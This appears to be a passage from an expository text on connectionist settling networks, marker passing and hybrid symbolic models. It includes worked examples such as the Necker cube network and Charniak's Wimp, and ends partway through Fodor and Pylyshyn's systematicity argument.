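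McClelland and Rumelhart also gave the model the word WORK with the last letter partly hidden, so that the visible features fitted either K or R. At first the nodes for K and R rise together. The only word node consistent with everything visible is "work", and by about the fourth cycle its feedback begins to lift K above R. The node for "word" also rises at first, because three of its letters match, but inhibition from "work" then pushes it below its resting level. K's activation approaches 0.8, while R stays moderately active on its visual evidence alone, because the model has no inhibition between letters.

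People also see letters more easily in pronounceable non-words such as MAVE. The model has no node for MAVE and no spelling rules, but MAVE partly activates words such as "gave" and "move", whose combined feedback strengthens the letters they share with it. This is good evidence that settling among stored words can produce some behaviour that seems to need rules. It is weaker evidence for the particular weights, which came from a long search for values that fit the experiments. Only the timing of the mask and the probability of detecting a feature could vary between experiments.

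### Why a symmetric network comes to rest

McClelland and Rumelhart relied on simulation because their model was too complicated to analyse. For a narrower class of networks, John Hopfield showed in 1982 that settling must end. Suppose that each unit is either 0 or 1, that the weight from *i* to *j* equals the weight from *j* to *i*, and that no unit has a link to itself. Give each unit a constant input *b*ᵢ, which combines outside evidence with its threshold. The energy of the network is then

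*E* = −Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ − Σ *b*ᵢ *x*ᵢ,

with each pair of units counted once. Energy is low when units with positive links are on together and units with negative links are not. Feldman (1985), in *Energy and the Behavior of Connectionist Models*, uses the same quantity with the sign reversed and calls it "goodness".

Now let one unit, *k*, update while the others stay as they are. Only the terms that contain *x*ₖ can change, so

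Δ*E* = −Δ*x*ₖ × (Σ *w*ₖⱼ *x*ⱼ + *b*ₖ) = −Δ*x*ₖ × (net input to *k*).

The unit switches on if its net input is positive and off otherwise. Δ*x*ₖ is therefore 1 or 0 when the net input is positive, and −1 or 0 when it is negative. The product of the net input and Δ*x*ₖ is never negative, so the energy never rises. If the net input is exactly zero, the energy stays the same and the unit can only switch off. Since the network has a finite number of states, it must eventually stop changing.

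The proof requires symmetric connections because a unit's input then measures how switching that unit would affect the whole network. If A excites B while B inhibits A, the two units can cycle: A switches on, B follows and switches A off, B loses its support and switches off, and the cycle starts again. The proof also does not cover the interactive activation model, because its letters inhibit words but its words do not inhibit letters.

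### The Necker cube by hand

A Necker cube is a line drawing of a wire cube, made of two overlapping squares with their corners joined. Either square can look like the front. In *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982), Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used the drawing to illustrate a stable coalition, a set of nodes that keep one another active while suppressing a rival set.

A small version, with invented weights, needs six nodes. Call the corner of the lower-left square that lies inside the other square P, and the corner of the upper-right square that lies inside the lower-left one Q. One reading consists of "lower-left square in front", "P near" and "Q far". The other consists of "upper-right square in front", "P far" and "Q near". Nodes in the same reading have links of +1, nodes in different readings have links of −1, and the drawing gives every node a constant input of 0.5.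 All six start on, with an energy of 0, and they update one at a time:

| Node that updates | Net input | Result | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-left square in front | 0.5 + 2 − 3 = −0.5 | switches off | −0.5 |
| Upper-right square in front | 0.5 + 2 − 2 = 0.5 | stays on | −0.5 |
| P near | 0.5 + 1 − 3 = −1.5 | switches off | −2.0 |
| P far | 0.5 + 2 − 1 = 1.5 | stays on | −2.0 |
| Q far | 0.5 + 0 − 3 = −2.5 | switches off | −4.5 |
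| Q near | 0.5 + 2 − 0 = 2.5 | stays on | −4.5 |

A second pass changes nothing, so the network has settled on the cube with its upper-right square in front. It did so only because a node for the other reading happened to update first. If the updates had started with "upper-right square in front" and each later pair had been swapped, the result would have been the opposite. No mixture of the two readings is stable, so the network never settles on an impossible cube.

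If all six nodes update at the same moment, each has a net input of −0.5 and they all switch off. On the next step, each has a net input of 0.5 and they all switch on again. This cycle repeats forever. Feldman gives a similar example with two competing words.

People who keep looking at a Necker cube see it flip between two interpretations. The six-node network cannot do this, because it would have to raise its energy to leave its resting state. A model of the flipping needs an additional mechanism, such as nodes that become less responsive the longer they stay active.

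### Grammar that builds a network

The cube's nodes and links were chosen by hand. A natural next step for a hybrid is to have a symbolic program build the network, so that settling only has to select among the readings. David Waltz and Jordan Pollack's 1985 parser works this way. Selman (1989), in *Connectionist systems for natural language understanding*, describes its four levels: input words, syntax, word senses and context. A chart parser, a conventional program that tabulates every phrase the grammar allows in the sentence, supplies the syntactic level with all possible parses. The sense level contains every meaning of each word. The context level links concepts through shared microfeatures, so that "weekend" can activate "restaurant" and "bar" as well as "day".

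Pollack and Waltz's earlier version includes the example "John ate up the street". The sentence can mean that John consumed the street, with "up" as a particle belonging to "ate", or that he ate somewhere along it, with "up" as a preposition. Each reading has its own phrase nodes. Phrases and their parts excite each other, while phrases that compete for the same word inhibit each other.

With syntax alone, the network is inconsistent at first. The sentence node for the preposition reading leads its rival, but the verb-phrase node for "ate up" leads the verb-phrase node for the preposition reading. After about 30 cycles, the preposition reading wins at both levels. Strengthening the link from "up" to "particle" suppresses the preposition reading instead, and much sooner. Pollack and Waltz then added information about meaning, using four nodes that encode streets as good places to eat but bad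 things to eat. The particle reading was declining rapidly by cycle 15.

A grammar determines which phrases exist and which of them conflict. Spreading activation could not supply this information, but it can choose between the two readings the grammar permits by weighing a weak preference about "up" together with a fact about streets. A parser that tried readings in a fixed order would need extra machinery to do this. In these 1982 experiments, however, Pollack and Waltz built the networks by hand and had not yet finished the program that would assemble them.

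Garrison Cottrell and Steven Small's 1983 model had no explicit syntax, but it shows how a network can change its reading as words arrive. After "A man threw", the node for propelling something is active, but the node for vomiting is not, because its link from "threw" is weaker. "Up" then gives the vomiting node enough support to overtake and suppress the propelling node. When "a ball" follows, the first reading returns because a ball is something a person can propel.

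Some revisions depend on more than word associations. In *Massively-Parallel Inferencing for Natural Language Understanding and Memory Retrieval*, Lange considers the sentence "John put the pot inside the dishwasher because the police were coming". Before "because", the pot is probably a saucepan that John is cleaning. After the full sentence, it may be marijuana that he is hiding. The evidence for marijuana comes from a chain of inferences about hiding things and avoiding punishment, so the network needs a way to make those inferences before they can affect how it settles.

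### Construction, then integration

*The role of knowledge in discourse comprehension* (Kintsch, 1988) extended the approach from sentences to whole texts. Its construction-integration model works through a text in cycles, each with two phases. During construction, rules turn the words into propositions, which are relations with their arguments filled in, such as COLLAPSE(BUILDINGS). The words and propositions also activate associated knowledge and possible inferences, whether or not they suit the context, so the resulting network has many irrelevant and contradictory nodes. During integration, activation spreads through the network until it stabilises, and nodes that do not fit the rest lose their activation.

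Suppose construction has turned "All the buildings had collapsed except the mint" into nodes for the buildings, a coin mint and a mint sweet. In this example, the weights are invented. Each node has a link of 1 to itself, which preserves its activation. The buildings have a link of 0.5 to the coin mint and none to the sweet, and the two mints have a link of −0.5 to each other. All three nodes start with an activation of 1. Each cycle multiplies the activations by the weights, sets negative results to zero and rescales the values so that the largest is 1.

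| | start | after 1 cycle | after 2 cycles | after 3 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| buildings | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| mint (coins) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| mint (sweet) | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

The model predicts that readers briefly activate the wrong sense. Robert Till, Ernest Mross and Kintsch tested this in 1988 by showing people a sentence much like this one and then timing how quickly they recognised a related word. Shortly after "mint", people were faster on both "money" and "candy". By about half a second, they were faster only on "money". They became faster on "earthquake", which a reader must infer from the whole sentence, only at about a second.

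This timing fits indiscriminate activation followed by selection, but it does not show that the selection works by settling. A model that looked up every sense of a word and then used a symbolic rule to discard the wrong ones would predict the same order.

Settling does explain well how a general schema can influence understanding without filtering out whatever does not match it. Earlier schema theories tended to exclude such material. Kintsch (2005), in *An Overview of Top-Down and Bottom-Up Effects in Comprehension*, discusses an eight-sentence story about a woman who becomes annoyed on a trip to the grocery store. The grocery-shopping script, a stored outline of what normally happens on such a trip, has links to many of the story's propositions, so it becomes the most active node and helps connect them. For example, "pay" would attach to the script's slot for paying at the checkout. The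 woman's annoyance is not part of the script, but it also stays active because other propositions in the story support it.

Activation in such a network measures how well things fit together, not whether they are true, so a false statement that fits the rest of a story would still become highly active. Richter and Singer (2017) use a version of the model that adds a third process, validation, and report that readers often fail to revise their beliefs when they should.

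Paul Thagard's program ECHO (1989) applied the same method to competing explanations. Its nodes represent hypotheses and pieces of evidence. A hypothesis has positive links to the evidence it explains and negative links to hypotheses it contradicts, and the evidence nodes receive steady input. When the network for the combustion dispute settles, Lavoisier's oxygen hypotheses are active and the phlogiston hypotheses are not. As in the parser, the symbolic analysis comes first. A person has to decide what explains what before ECHO can compare the hypotheses.

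### Where settling breaks down

Selman's main criticism of the disambiguation networks is that each handles only a few sentences, with weights that its builders found by trial and error. A new sentence needs new nodes. For example, a sentence that mentions two balls needs two ball nodes. The alternative is to build one large network in advance, as Selman and Graeme Hirst did for parsing in 1985. Their network had a group of units for each use of a grammar rule, and additional units connected the groups into every possible parse tree. They could set the weights so that correct parses had the lowest energy, but the network worked only up to a fixed sentence length. Linking concepts directly also scales poorly. Waltz pointed out in *Connectionist Models* in 1987 that direct links between all of *n* concepts require *n*² connections, and he put *n* at a million or more.

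A network can also settle on a poor answer. In Feldman's example, the letters I and T are both present, and nodes for the words "I" and "IT" have thresholds of 0.5 and 1 and a link of −1 between them. If "I" updates first, its input minus its threshold is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it switches on. "IT" then receives 1 + 1 from the letters, less 1 for the link and 1 for its threshold, which leaves 0, so it stays off. The network is stuck with an energy of −0.5, although "IT" alone would have a lower energy, −1.

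Graded activation solves this case. If a unit's output equals its net input, up to a maximum of 1, "I" first rises only to 0.5. "IT" then reaches 1 + 1 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, "I" falls to 0 on its next update, and "IT" rises to 1. Because neither node is fully on at the start, the network can still settle on the better reading. This is an advantage over all-or-nothing search, but graded activation does not always find the better reading. Suppose that, after the cube network has settled, shading in the drawing adds 1 to the input of each node in the losing reading. Each node's net input is still 1.5 − 3 = −1.5, so these nodes stay off even with graded activation, although their reading would now have the lower energy, −7.5 against −4.5.

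Another remedy, simulated annealing, makes the updates partly random. A unit switches on with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−net input / *T*)),

where the "temperature" *T* starts high and falls gradually. At a high temperature, the network can climb out of a poor state. As *T* approaches zero, the rule becomes the original deterministic one. Feldman estimates that for a small problem, about ten reductions in temperature give the right answer most of the time, with an error rate of around 10%. Slower cooling reduces the errors but takes longer.

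Some of these failures may be an advantage for a psychologist. Many readers of "The prime number few" take "prime number" as a unit and cannot make sense of "few". The sentence is grammatical if "prime" means the best people and "number" is a verb. Pollack and Waltz suggest that such readers have inhibited the correct reading so strongly that they cannot recover it. They had not yet tested the idea, and failures count in a network's favor only if it fails on the sentences that people cannot understand and handles the rest.

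Carrying out steps in order is a deeper problem. Long addition repeats the same operation for each column, and a program does this by returning to the same instruction. A network whose energy falls with every change can never return to an earlier state, so it cannot contain a loop, or even a timer. Feldman found a way to make symmetric units fire in sequence, using links of strength 80, 60, 40 and 20 so that each unit can trigger the next but not the one before. The method depends on careful timing, and he advised against using it. Asymmetric links remove the restriction, since threshold units with such links can form any logic circuit, but the network is then no longer guaranteed to settle.

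Even for a single sentence, something has to determine when the network has finished. Waltz asks whether to wait until the activations barely change, until every node is fully on or off, or for a fixed time, and whether to reset the nodes afterwards. He admits that he and Pollack had assumed a quiet period before and after each sentence. In ordinary speech, the next sentence often begins immediately, when the network may still be settling on an interpretation of the previous one.

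## What a node's label does, and how marker passing uses it

Every node in the settling networks has a name, such as "Q near" or "mint (sweet)". Fodor and Pylyshyn argue in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that these names have no effect on what a network does. They write that node labels are "not part of the causal structure of the machine". If we rename the six nodes of the Necker cube network after vegetables, they switch on and off in the same order, and the same three stay on at the end.

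Their example is a network with a node labelled "A&B" and links from it to nodes labelled "A" and "B". Exciting "A&B" excites "A", so the network seems to infer A from A&B. But the "A&B" node does not contain the "A" node, even though its label contains the label "A". If the link went to a node labelled "C" instead, the network would infer C from A&B in the same way. A classical machine can apply its rule for "and" to "C&D" and get "C" without any new wiring, because the symbol "C" is part of the expression "C&D".

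In the classical machine, they say, "change the symbols and the system behaves quite differently". This is true when the change affects only one occurrence of a symbol. If "Fido is a dog" becomes "Fido is a xyz" while the rule about dogs stays the same, the two expressions no longer match and the program cannot conclude that Fido is a mammal. But if "xyz" replaces a symbol everywhere, the program runs as before, as the "waiter" example showed. In a spreading-activation network, "dog" is written once, on one node, and no process compares it with anything. So a fair test of whether labels matter is to change a name or a link type in one place and leave the others alone.

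### Labels that guide the builder

Fodor and Pylyshyn concede in a footnote that labels can affect how a network is built, because designers wire their machines to respect the relations that the labels express. They cite Dana Ballard's theorem prover, in which a mechanical procedure takes a set of node labels and produces a wired network. The labels affect that procedure, but it finishes before any reasoning starts. Lange likewise acknowledges that node names help to set up the network that interprets the dishwasher sentence, and to analyse it afterwards, but don't affect the spread of activation.

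This concession matters more the more often a network is built. Ballard's procedure wires a network before it proves anything. Waltz and Pollack's design calls for a new network for every sentence, and Kintsch's model alternates between building and settling as it works through a text. In the last two, a label such as "preposition" influences what happens next every few words. Even if the label acts only on the builder and not on the network itself, the builder is part of the system that does the understanding, so the label affects that system.

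### Marks that carry names

Marker passing uses names while the network runs. It sends discrete tags along the links, as Quillian's program did, and later steps can depend on which tag was sent.

The simplest version is NETL, a design for parallel hardware that Scott Fahlman published in 1979. *Massively Parallel Architectures for AI* (Fahlman, Hinton and Sejnowski, 1983) explains that each node can typically store 16 different one-bit markers and perform Boolean operations on them, while an external computer controls which markers the links pass. To find everything that is both yellow and edible, the computer puts one marker on yellow things and another on edible things, then selects the nodes that have both. This intersection takes a single operation, however large the two sets are. NETL can mark every animal in as many steps as there are links in the longest "is a" chain, whereas a serial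 machine needs time proportional to the number of animals.

Boolean operations can also handle the query that the Genghis Khan network could not handle. Let marker 1 stand for people, 2 for warlords, 3 for barbarians and 4 for Mongols. To find someone who is not a barbaric Mongol warlord, the computer selects nodes that have marker 1 but lack at least one of markers 2, 3 and 4. This excludes Genghis Khan and correctly keeps Attila. As before, something has to parse the sentence first.

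A NETL marker is a single bit. It does not record where it started, and if several copies reach a node at once, the node merges them. Only the external computer keeps track of what each marker stands for. Fahlman and colleagues judge marker passing very poor at handling imperfect matches, in which some features are weak or uncertain. They sketched a machine called Thistle that would add four eight-bit numbers to each node. Markers could control where the numbers went, and link weights could scale them.

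Programs that read text used richer marks. Hirst and Charniak (1982) traced the technique to NETL and applied it to ambiguous words. *Resolving lexical ambiguity computationally with spreading activation and Polaroid Words* (Hirst, 1988) describes a later version in which each mark is a list of all the nodes and links on its route. Given "Nadia's plane taxied to the terminal", the program sends marks from every known meaning of each word. Marks from "airplane" soon meet marks from "airport building" and from the verb sense of "taxi". Marks from the carpenter's plane, the taxicab and the computer terminal should meet nothing. Since each mark includes its route, the program can tell which meanings a path connects, and it selects those.

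### Links that let only some marks through

Marks that spread freely would also find a path from "airplane" to "computer terminal", because both are mechanical objects. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that a link in a connectionist diagram can mean only something like "sends activation to", but Hirst's links have types, which the program checks before it moves a mark. The programmer can attach a test to the name of a link type, and the test can use the mark's origin, its current node and the path between them. By default, marks go up an "is a" link, from "airplane" to "vehicle", but never down one, so a mark from "airplane" can reach "mechanical object" but can't continue down to "computer terminal".

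This label passes the test because changing it on one link changes where a mark can go. If the single link between "mechanical object" and "computer terminal" is renamed "has part", the mark may cross it. However, the rule still allows marks from "computer terminal" to climb to "mechanical object" and meet the others there. Hirst limits marks to five links by default and proposes an "anti-promiscuity rule", which stops marks from travelling on from nodes with too many connections. Neither measure rules out marks meeting at such a node.

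Typed links can carry activation as well as marks. *A Case for Symbolic/Sub-symbolic Hybrids* (Rose and Belew, 1989) describes SCALIR, a program for finding legal documents. It has one set of nodes for terms, court cases and sections of statutes, and two sets of links between them. The links in one set have weights but no labels, and SCALIR adjusts the weights based on users' reactions to the results. The links in the other set have labels, and each passes only activation of the matching type. If a user asks for all cases that dispute a certain decision, activation leaves that decision only along links for negative citations, such as overrulings, and may then spread to cases generally related to those.

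Rose and Belew quote Fodor and Pylyshyn's sentence about labels and turn it into a criterion that depends on whether the processing uses the labels, not just on whether they exist. Under this criterion, SCALIR's weighted links are connectionist even though the nodes they join have names, and its labelled links are symbolic even though they carry real numbers. It also implies that a network with only "is a" links, one kind of marker and every weight equal to 1 is neither symbolic nor connectionist, because its labels cannot select anything and its weights contain no knowledge.

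### Too many paths

As with Quillian's tags, a path between two concepts doesn't show that their connection matters. Charniak (1986), in *A Neat Theory of Marker Passing*, handles this with a separate path checker. His program, Wimp, reads short stories. Each of its marks has five parts: the origin, the node it has just left, the link it used, a date, and a number he calls "zorch", which measures the mark's strength. When a mark leaves a node, Wimp divides its zorch by the number of branches there, and marking stops once the zorch falls below 1. In his example, marks start with a zorch of 75, so passing through three nodes with five branches each reduces it to 15, then 3, then 0.6.

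When two marks meet, the strength of the whole path is

initial zorch² / (product of the numbers of branches at the nodes on the path).

If two marks each leave an origin with five branches and meet at a node with three branches, their path strength is 75² / (5 × 3 × 5) = 75. If they meet at a hub with 60 branches, it is 3.75.

For "Jack went to the supermarket", Wimp finds a path from the going event through "shopping" and "supermarket shopping" to the supermarket. The checker looks up the formula that each link name stands for and treats the path as the outline of a proof. The proof works if Wimp assumes that some supermarket shopping is taking place, that Jack's going is a step in it, and that this supermarket is where it happens. From these three assumptions, Wimp correctly predicts three things in the sentence: that there is a supermarket, that there is a going event, and that the supermarket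 is its destination. Wimp accepts a path if it yields at least as many correct predictions as it needs assumptions, so it concludes that Jack is going shopping. The proof depends on the link names, and would fail if "store of" and "going step" were exchanged on this path.

The zorch does much less. It limits how far the marks travel and orders the paths, but the checker examines nearly all of them and decides by counting predictions and assumptions, so a fixed search order would usually give the same result. Rose and Belew make a similar point by adding numbers to an ordinary marker passer one step at a time. They give each marker a counter for path length, then divide it at branches, then multiply it by a little less than 1 at every link. The system is still symbolic because the multipliers are unrelated to the data, even though the programmer may call the counters "activation" and the multipliers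 "weights".

The checker has to reject most of the paths it receives. Wimp's database had only about 75 nodes and 225 facts, yet an average call to the marker passer returned about 40 paths. Roughly 20 were easily recognised junk, such as "boy" and "dog" meeting at "animal". Of the other 20, about two were good. Peter Norvig, whose *Marker Passing as a Weak Method for Text Inferencing* (Norvig, 1989) used marks to recognise six general classes of inference, told Charniak that he had found a similar ratio. Charniak feared that the ratio would get worse in a larger database, and he noted with some relief that his account of what paths mean doesn't depend on using marks to find them.

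Paths in marker passing are all-or-nothing, which Lange calls one of the method's main drawbacks. This also affects cases where the evidence is balanced. "Jack got a rope" might mean that he will jump rope or hang up laundry. If both explanations score the same, Wimp accepts neither, discards its calculations and waits for more evidence. A settling network would keep both explanations active to some degree.

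Hirst's program has the opposite fault of accepting some paths too quickly. In "The astronomer married the star", the marks connect "astronomer" to the astronomical sense of "star", and the program chooses that sense without checking whether it fits the verb "married". Many readers make the same mistake, so a psychologist might count the error in the program's favor. But nobody is misled by "The lawyer stopped at the bar for a drink", although "lawyer" is obviously connected to the legal sense of "bar". To tell these cases apart, the program needs a measure of how strong a path is. Hirst had only the path's length and a cut-off on the number of links at a node, which he called "magic numbers". He doubted that a path could be good at *N* links and bad at *N* + 1, since activation in memory seems to be continuous.

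### From a letter opener to a weapon

Hendler's 1987 paper, *Marker-Passing and Microfeatures*, used continuous activation for a task that marks cannot do. His system stores the fact that a knife is a weapon. It also has a concept of a letter opener, but not the fact that one can serve as a weapon, so no path of ordinary links leads from "letter opener" to "weapon".

Marking starts at "letter opener" with a limited amount of zorch, which the system divides at each branch. When zorch reaches microfeatures, it becomes activation and spreads to other concepts that share them. "Knife" has many of the same microfeatures, so it becomes active enough to restart the marking. The new marks then follow the "is a" link from "knife" to "weapon".

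A small example shows why the switch to activation matters. The features, the numbers and the threshold are invented, and the example assumes that features divide their activation as concepts do. "Letter opener" divides 60 units of activation equally among its four links, so "office supply", "pointed", "metal" and "hand-held" receive 15 each. The last three are features, and each then divides its 15 among the other concepts that have it.

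| | from "pointed" | from "metal" | from "hand-held" | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| knife | 7.5 | 5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| pencil | 7.5 | 0 | 5 | 12.5 |
| spoon | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| radiator | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

With a threshold of 15, marking restarts only at "knife". If the features had been ordinary links, marks would have reached all four concepts, and a path checker would have had to consider every resulting path, including the one that joins a letter opener to a radiator because both are metal. No single shared feature is enough to pick out the knife, but their sum is.

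This system is strictly a hybrid because its results depend on both its labels and its activations. If the "is a" link between "knife" and "weapon" were changed to "stored with", a letter opener would no longer be a candidate weapon. If a fixed search through the features replaced the activations, "spoon" would be as good a starting point as "knife". The result is still a suggestion, not a proof. One can't tell from a total of 17.5 that "pointed" contributed more than any other feature, even though being pointed matters much more than being hand-held to whether something is a weapon.

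Hendler acknowledged that the model had no link weights and no inhibition. Without weights, a feature's influence depends on how many concepts share it, regardless of its relevance. If the example network also included the facts that thorns and cactuses are pointed, "pointed" would divide its 15 among four concepts, the knife's total would fall to 13.75, and marking would never restart. The system would then lose its only route from letter openers to weapons. Without inhibition, "pencil" and "spoon" also stay active, so only the threshold can keep them out.

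### Links that the network learns

The 1988 version gets its weights from training. Hendler trained a network with six input units, three hidden units and eight output units by backpropagation, until each of eight input patterns turned on its own output unit. The hidden units serve as microfeatures that nobody has named. He then ignored the inputs and let activation spread from one output unit through the hidden units to the others, dividing it by the number of branches at each stage. For output units *i* and *j*, this gives

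link from *i* to *j* = (1/24) × Σ (weight between *i* and *h* × weight between *j* and *h*),

where the sum runs over the three hidden units *h*, and 24 is 3 branches times 8. The first output unit has learned weights of −4.98, 4.40 and −2.82, and the second has −6.99, −4.99 and −2.23. The products are 34.81, −21.96 and 6.29. Their sum is 19.14, so the derived link has a strength of 0.80.

The link weights only roughly match Hendler's report that the strongest links join units whose input patterns have the most in common and the weakest join those with the least. The patterns 000000 and 000011 agree in four of six places and have the link of 0.80 given above, but 000011 and 001100 agree in only two and have a stronger link, 1.02. All four pairs that agree in no places do have negative links, from −0.79 to −2.42.

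Hendler then applied the method to a word-sense network that Garrison Cottrell had built with hand-set weights. He trained a new network on four sentences, in which John or Bob threw either the ball or the fight. The 16 output units stood for the words, their senses, and roles such as the agent of throwing. After training, he derived links between the output units and ran activation over them. Activating the words of "John threw the fight" gave positive activation to the sense of losing on purpose and negative activation to "propel". With "ball" in place of "fight", the activation went to "propel". So examples can supply the knowledge that builders of localist networks put in by hand, although Hendler called the test contrived.

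The 1988 system can learn its links, unlike the 1987 system, but it no longer uses labels. Exchanging *i* and *j* in the formula changes nothing, so every derived link is equally strong in both directions. This symmetry helps the network settle, as Hopfield's proof showed, but it prevents a derived link from expressing a one-way relation such as "a knife is a weapon". A derived link also has no type that marker passing could use. Hendler decided which output unit would stand for "propel" when he wrote the training targets, and after that its name has no influence.

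### Are nodes symbols already?

Rosenbloom (2023), in *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis*, proposes avoiding this choice by counting the nodes themselves as symbols. He defines a symbol as an atom, something that has no smaller atoms as parts and is distinct from other atoms. It need not be able to combine into expressions or stand for anything. A symbol with "quantitative metadata", a number that affects how the system processes it, is a hybrid symbol. A node with an activation and a link with a weight both fit this description. Rosenbloom's hybrid symbol systems hypothesis holds that systems of this kind are necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action. The successes of neural networks, which seemed to be evidence against Newell and Simon's original hypothesis, therefore support the hybrid version.

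A node's identity matters. Suppose two input nodes have links of weight 2 and −1 to an output node. If the first has an activation of 1 and the second 0, the output is 2. If the activations are swapped, the output is −1. The network therefore depends on discrete elements as well as numbers, so a description in terms of continuous quantities alone is incomplete.

All of this is consistent with Fodor and Pylyshyn, and Rosenbloom doesn't suppose otherwise. He works through a small network that maps one word to another. An encoder outside the network turns the input word into activations, and from then on the word is "epiphenomenal" to the processing, a point he supports by quoting their sentence about labels. The node's place in the network has a causal role, but its name still has none. His atoms also lack the abilities that made symbols useful. A node stays where it is, and the network cannot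 copy it into another expression or check whether two expressions contain the same one. Hirst's marks, by contrast, are copies of node names that travel, and the program compares them when they meet.

The broad definition also makes the claim that symbols are necessary easy to satisfy. Almost any computer model of a brain would consist of distinct cells with numbers attached, but so does a spreadsheet of daily temperatures. Newell and Simon's claim is easier to prove wrong, because it implies that a thinking network must contain expressions it can copy and take apart. Rosenbloom thinks we can't resolve whether neural networks have or need such traditional symbols without more evidence.

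His second hypothesis, about cognitive architectures, is more substantive. A purely symbolic machine can simulate arithmetic on activations, because it can compute anything computable. But if a mind has to do statistics as fast as it handles symbols, building the statistics out of symbol operations is too slow, and the architecture needs numbers from the start. That is a good reason to add activation to a symbolic system, but it doesn't give the network's labels any new function.

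### Meaning from links alone

Some modellers want node names to play no part in the computation. In *Neurally Implementable Semantic Networks*, Evans and Collins (2013) argue that because neurons and synapses have no labels, a semantic network that runs in a brain must get the meaning of each node from its links to other nodes and to events in the environment. They allow links to have a direction and a weight but no type.

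Relations then have to become nodes. To store that flower 217 is in garden 11, the network uses a node for this instance of the relation, linked to the flower, the garden, and a general node for "includes/is within". Further nodes mark the positions of includer and included. Each instance needs its own position nodes because one thing can occupy opposite positions in different relations, like a line segment that is to the left of one neighbour and to the right of another. General nodes reduce the number of links. If 100 flowers share 20 traits, linking each flower to a "flower" node and that node to the traits takes 120 links, whereas storing the traits separately for every flower takes 2,000.

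This view depends on the network's links to the environment. Suppose we erase all the labels from a network about things above and below one another, and that swapping "top" and "bottom" throughout would leave the pattern of links unchanged. Only a connection to something outside the network, such as the sight of a cup on a table, can then determine which is which. Evans and Collins accept this and say that every node would be meaningless without such connections.

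This kind of wiring can serve the same function as a typed link. Suppose a position node becomes active only when two of its neighbours are active, and the rest of the stored fact then becomes active too. Activating "garden 11" together with the general node "includer" activates the garden's position node, which in turn activates the flower. Activating "garden 11" together with "included" does not, because no position node has links to both. The network can therefore distinguish what is in the garden from what the garden is in without any process reading a label.

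But every fact needs its own nodes, as Evans and Collins recognise. They accept that a system neurons could implement will probably need these extra nodes, and they let the network discard nodes it no longer needs. A network that has stored "John loves Mary" still needs a new relation node and new position nodes before it can represent "Mary loves John", and the scheme doesn't guarantee that it can form them.

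## The systematicity argument against connectionism

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) conclude that the mind is not a connectionist network, except perhaps at the level of its hardware. They start from four features of thought and argue that only representations with parts can explain them. In their view, a network that has stored "John loves Mary" but cannot yet represent "Mary loves John" models a kind of mind that does not exist.

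### From endless sentences to matching thoughts

Productivity is the ability to understand indefinitely many sentences. A finite brain can have it only by building thoughts from reusable parts. Lengthening a Turing machine's tape gives it more memory without changing its program, much as pencil and paper let a person do longer sums. But adding units to a network changes its connections, which are its program. David Rumelhart and James McClelland rejected the premise that people are productive in this sense, because hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat" also has clauses inside clauses, and everyone can follow it. Still, nobody has understood infinitely many sentences, so the premise depends on an idealisation, and Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore rest their case on a weaker premise.

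This weaker premise is systematicity, the claim that being able to think one thought goes with being able to think certain others. A tourist with a phrase book could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's, but a native speaker who can say one can always say the other. If a sentence can consist of a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase, and "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, then anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses, so the ability to think these thoughts must be systematic too, and the obvious explanation is that thoughts, like sentences, are built from shared parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the claim to animals. An animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square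 is larger than the triangle should also be able to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They cite no experiment for this and describe it as a bet.

Compositionality requires "loves" to contribute the same meaning to both thoughts; otherwise, understanding one would not help with understanding the other. Smolensky had suggested that the representation of a concept such as coffee varies somewhat with context, and that these representations share only a family resemblance. Fodor and Pylyshyn answer with an inference: turtles are slower than rabbits, rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This is valid only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. The relations must share more than transitivity. "Furrier than" is also transitive, but "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are furrier than Ferraris" do not imply that turtles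 are slower than Ferraris.

The last feature is inferential coherence, which means that people who can draw an inference can also draw others of the same logical form. For example, people who can conclude that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store", and from a version with four names, can also conclude it from a version with three.

### One rule or thousands of links

Fodor and Pylyshyn's classical machine uses one rule to draw inferences from any conjunction, even one as complex as "(A or B or C) & (D or E or F)". In the connectionist network they compare it with, the "A&B" node has no parts, so each inference needs a separate link.

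One hundred simple sentences can form 10,000 ordered conjunctions of two. The network needs a node for each conjunction and about 20,000 links to draw the inferences. Adding a 101st sentence requires another 201 conjunction nodes in the network, but only one new symbol and no new rule in the classical machine.

Fodor and Pylyshyn object more to the links' independence than to the resources the links require. Removing one link leaves the others working, so connectionist architecture allows a mind that can infer A from "A&B" but not from "A&C". It also allows a mind that can simplify conjunctions with one, three or five parts but not those with two, four or six, or one that can simplify only the premises it acquired on Tuesdays.

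A connectionist could decide to build only networks with complete sets of links. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that a theory of the mind must also explain "how nature contrives to produce only systematic minds". The only mechanism they know of that would do this is classical architecture.

### Two facts at once

Geoffrey Hinton had suggested another way to represent relations, using features that combine a person with a role. "John loves Mary" then activates {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}, while "Mary loves John" activates {Mary-agent, loves, John-patient}, so the network can distinguish the two thoughts.

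The scheme fails when there are two facts. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates John-agent, Bill-agent, loves, hates, Mary-patient and Sally-patient. "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" activates the same six features, and so do the two thoughts in which John hates and Bill loves. No feature in the set records whether Mary is loved or hated.

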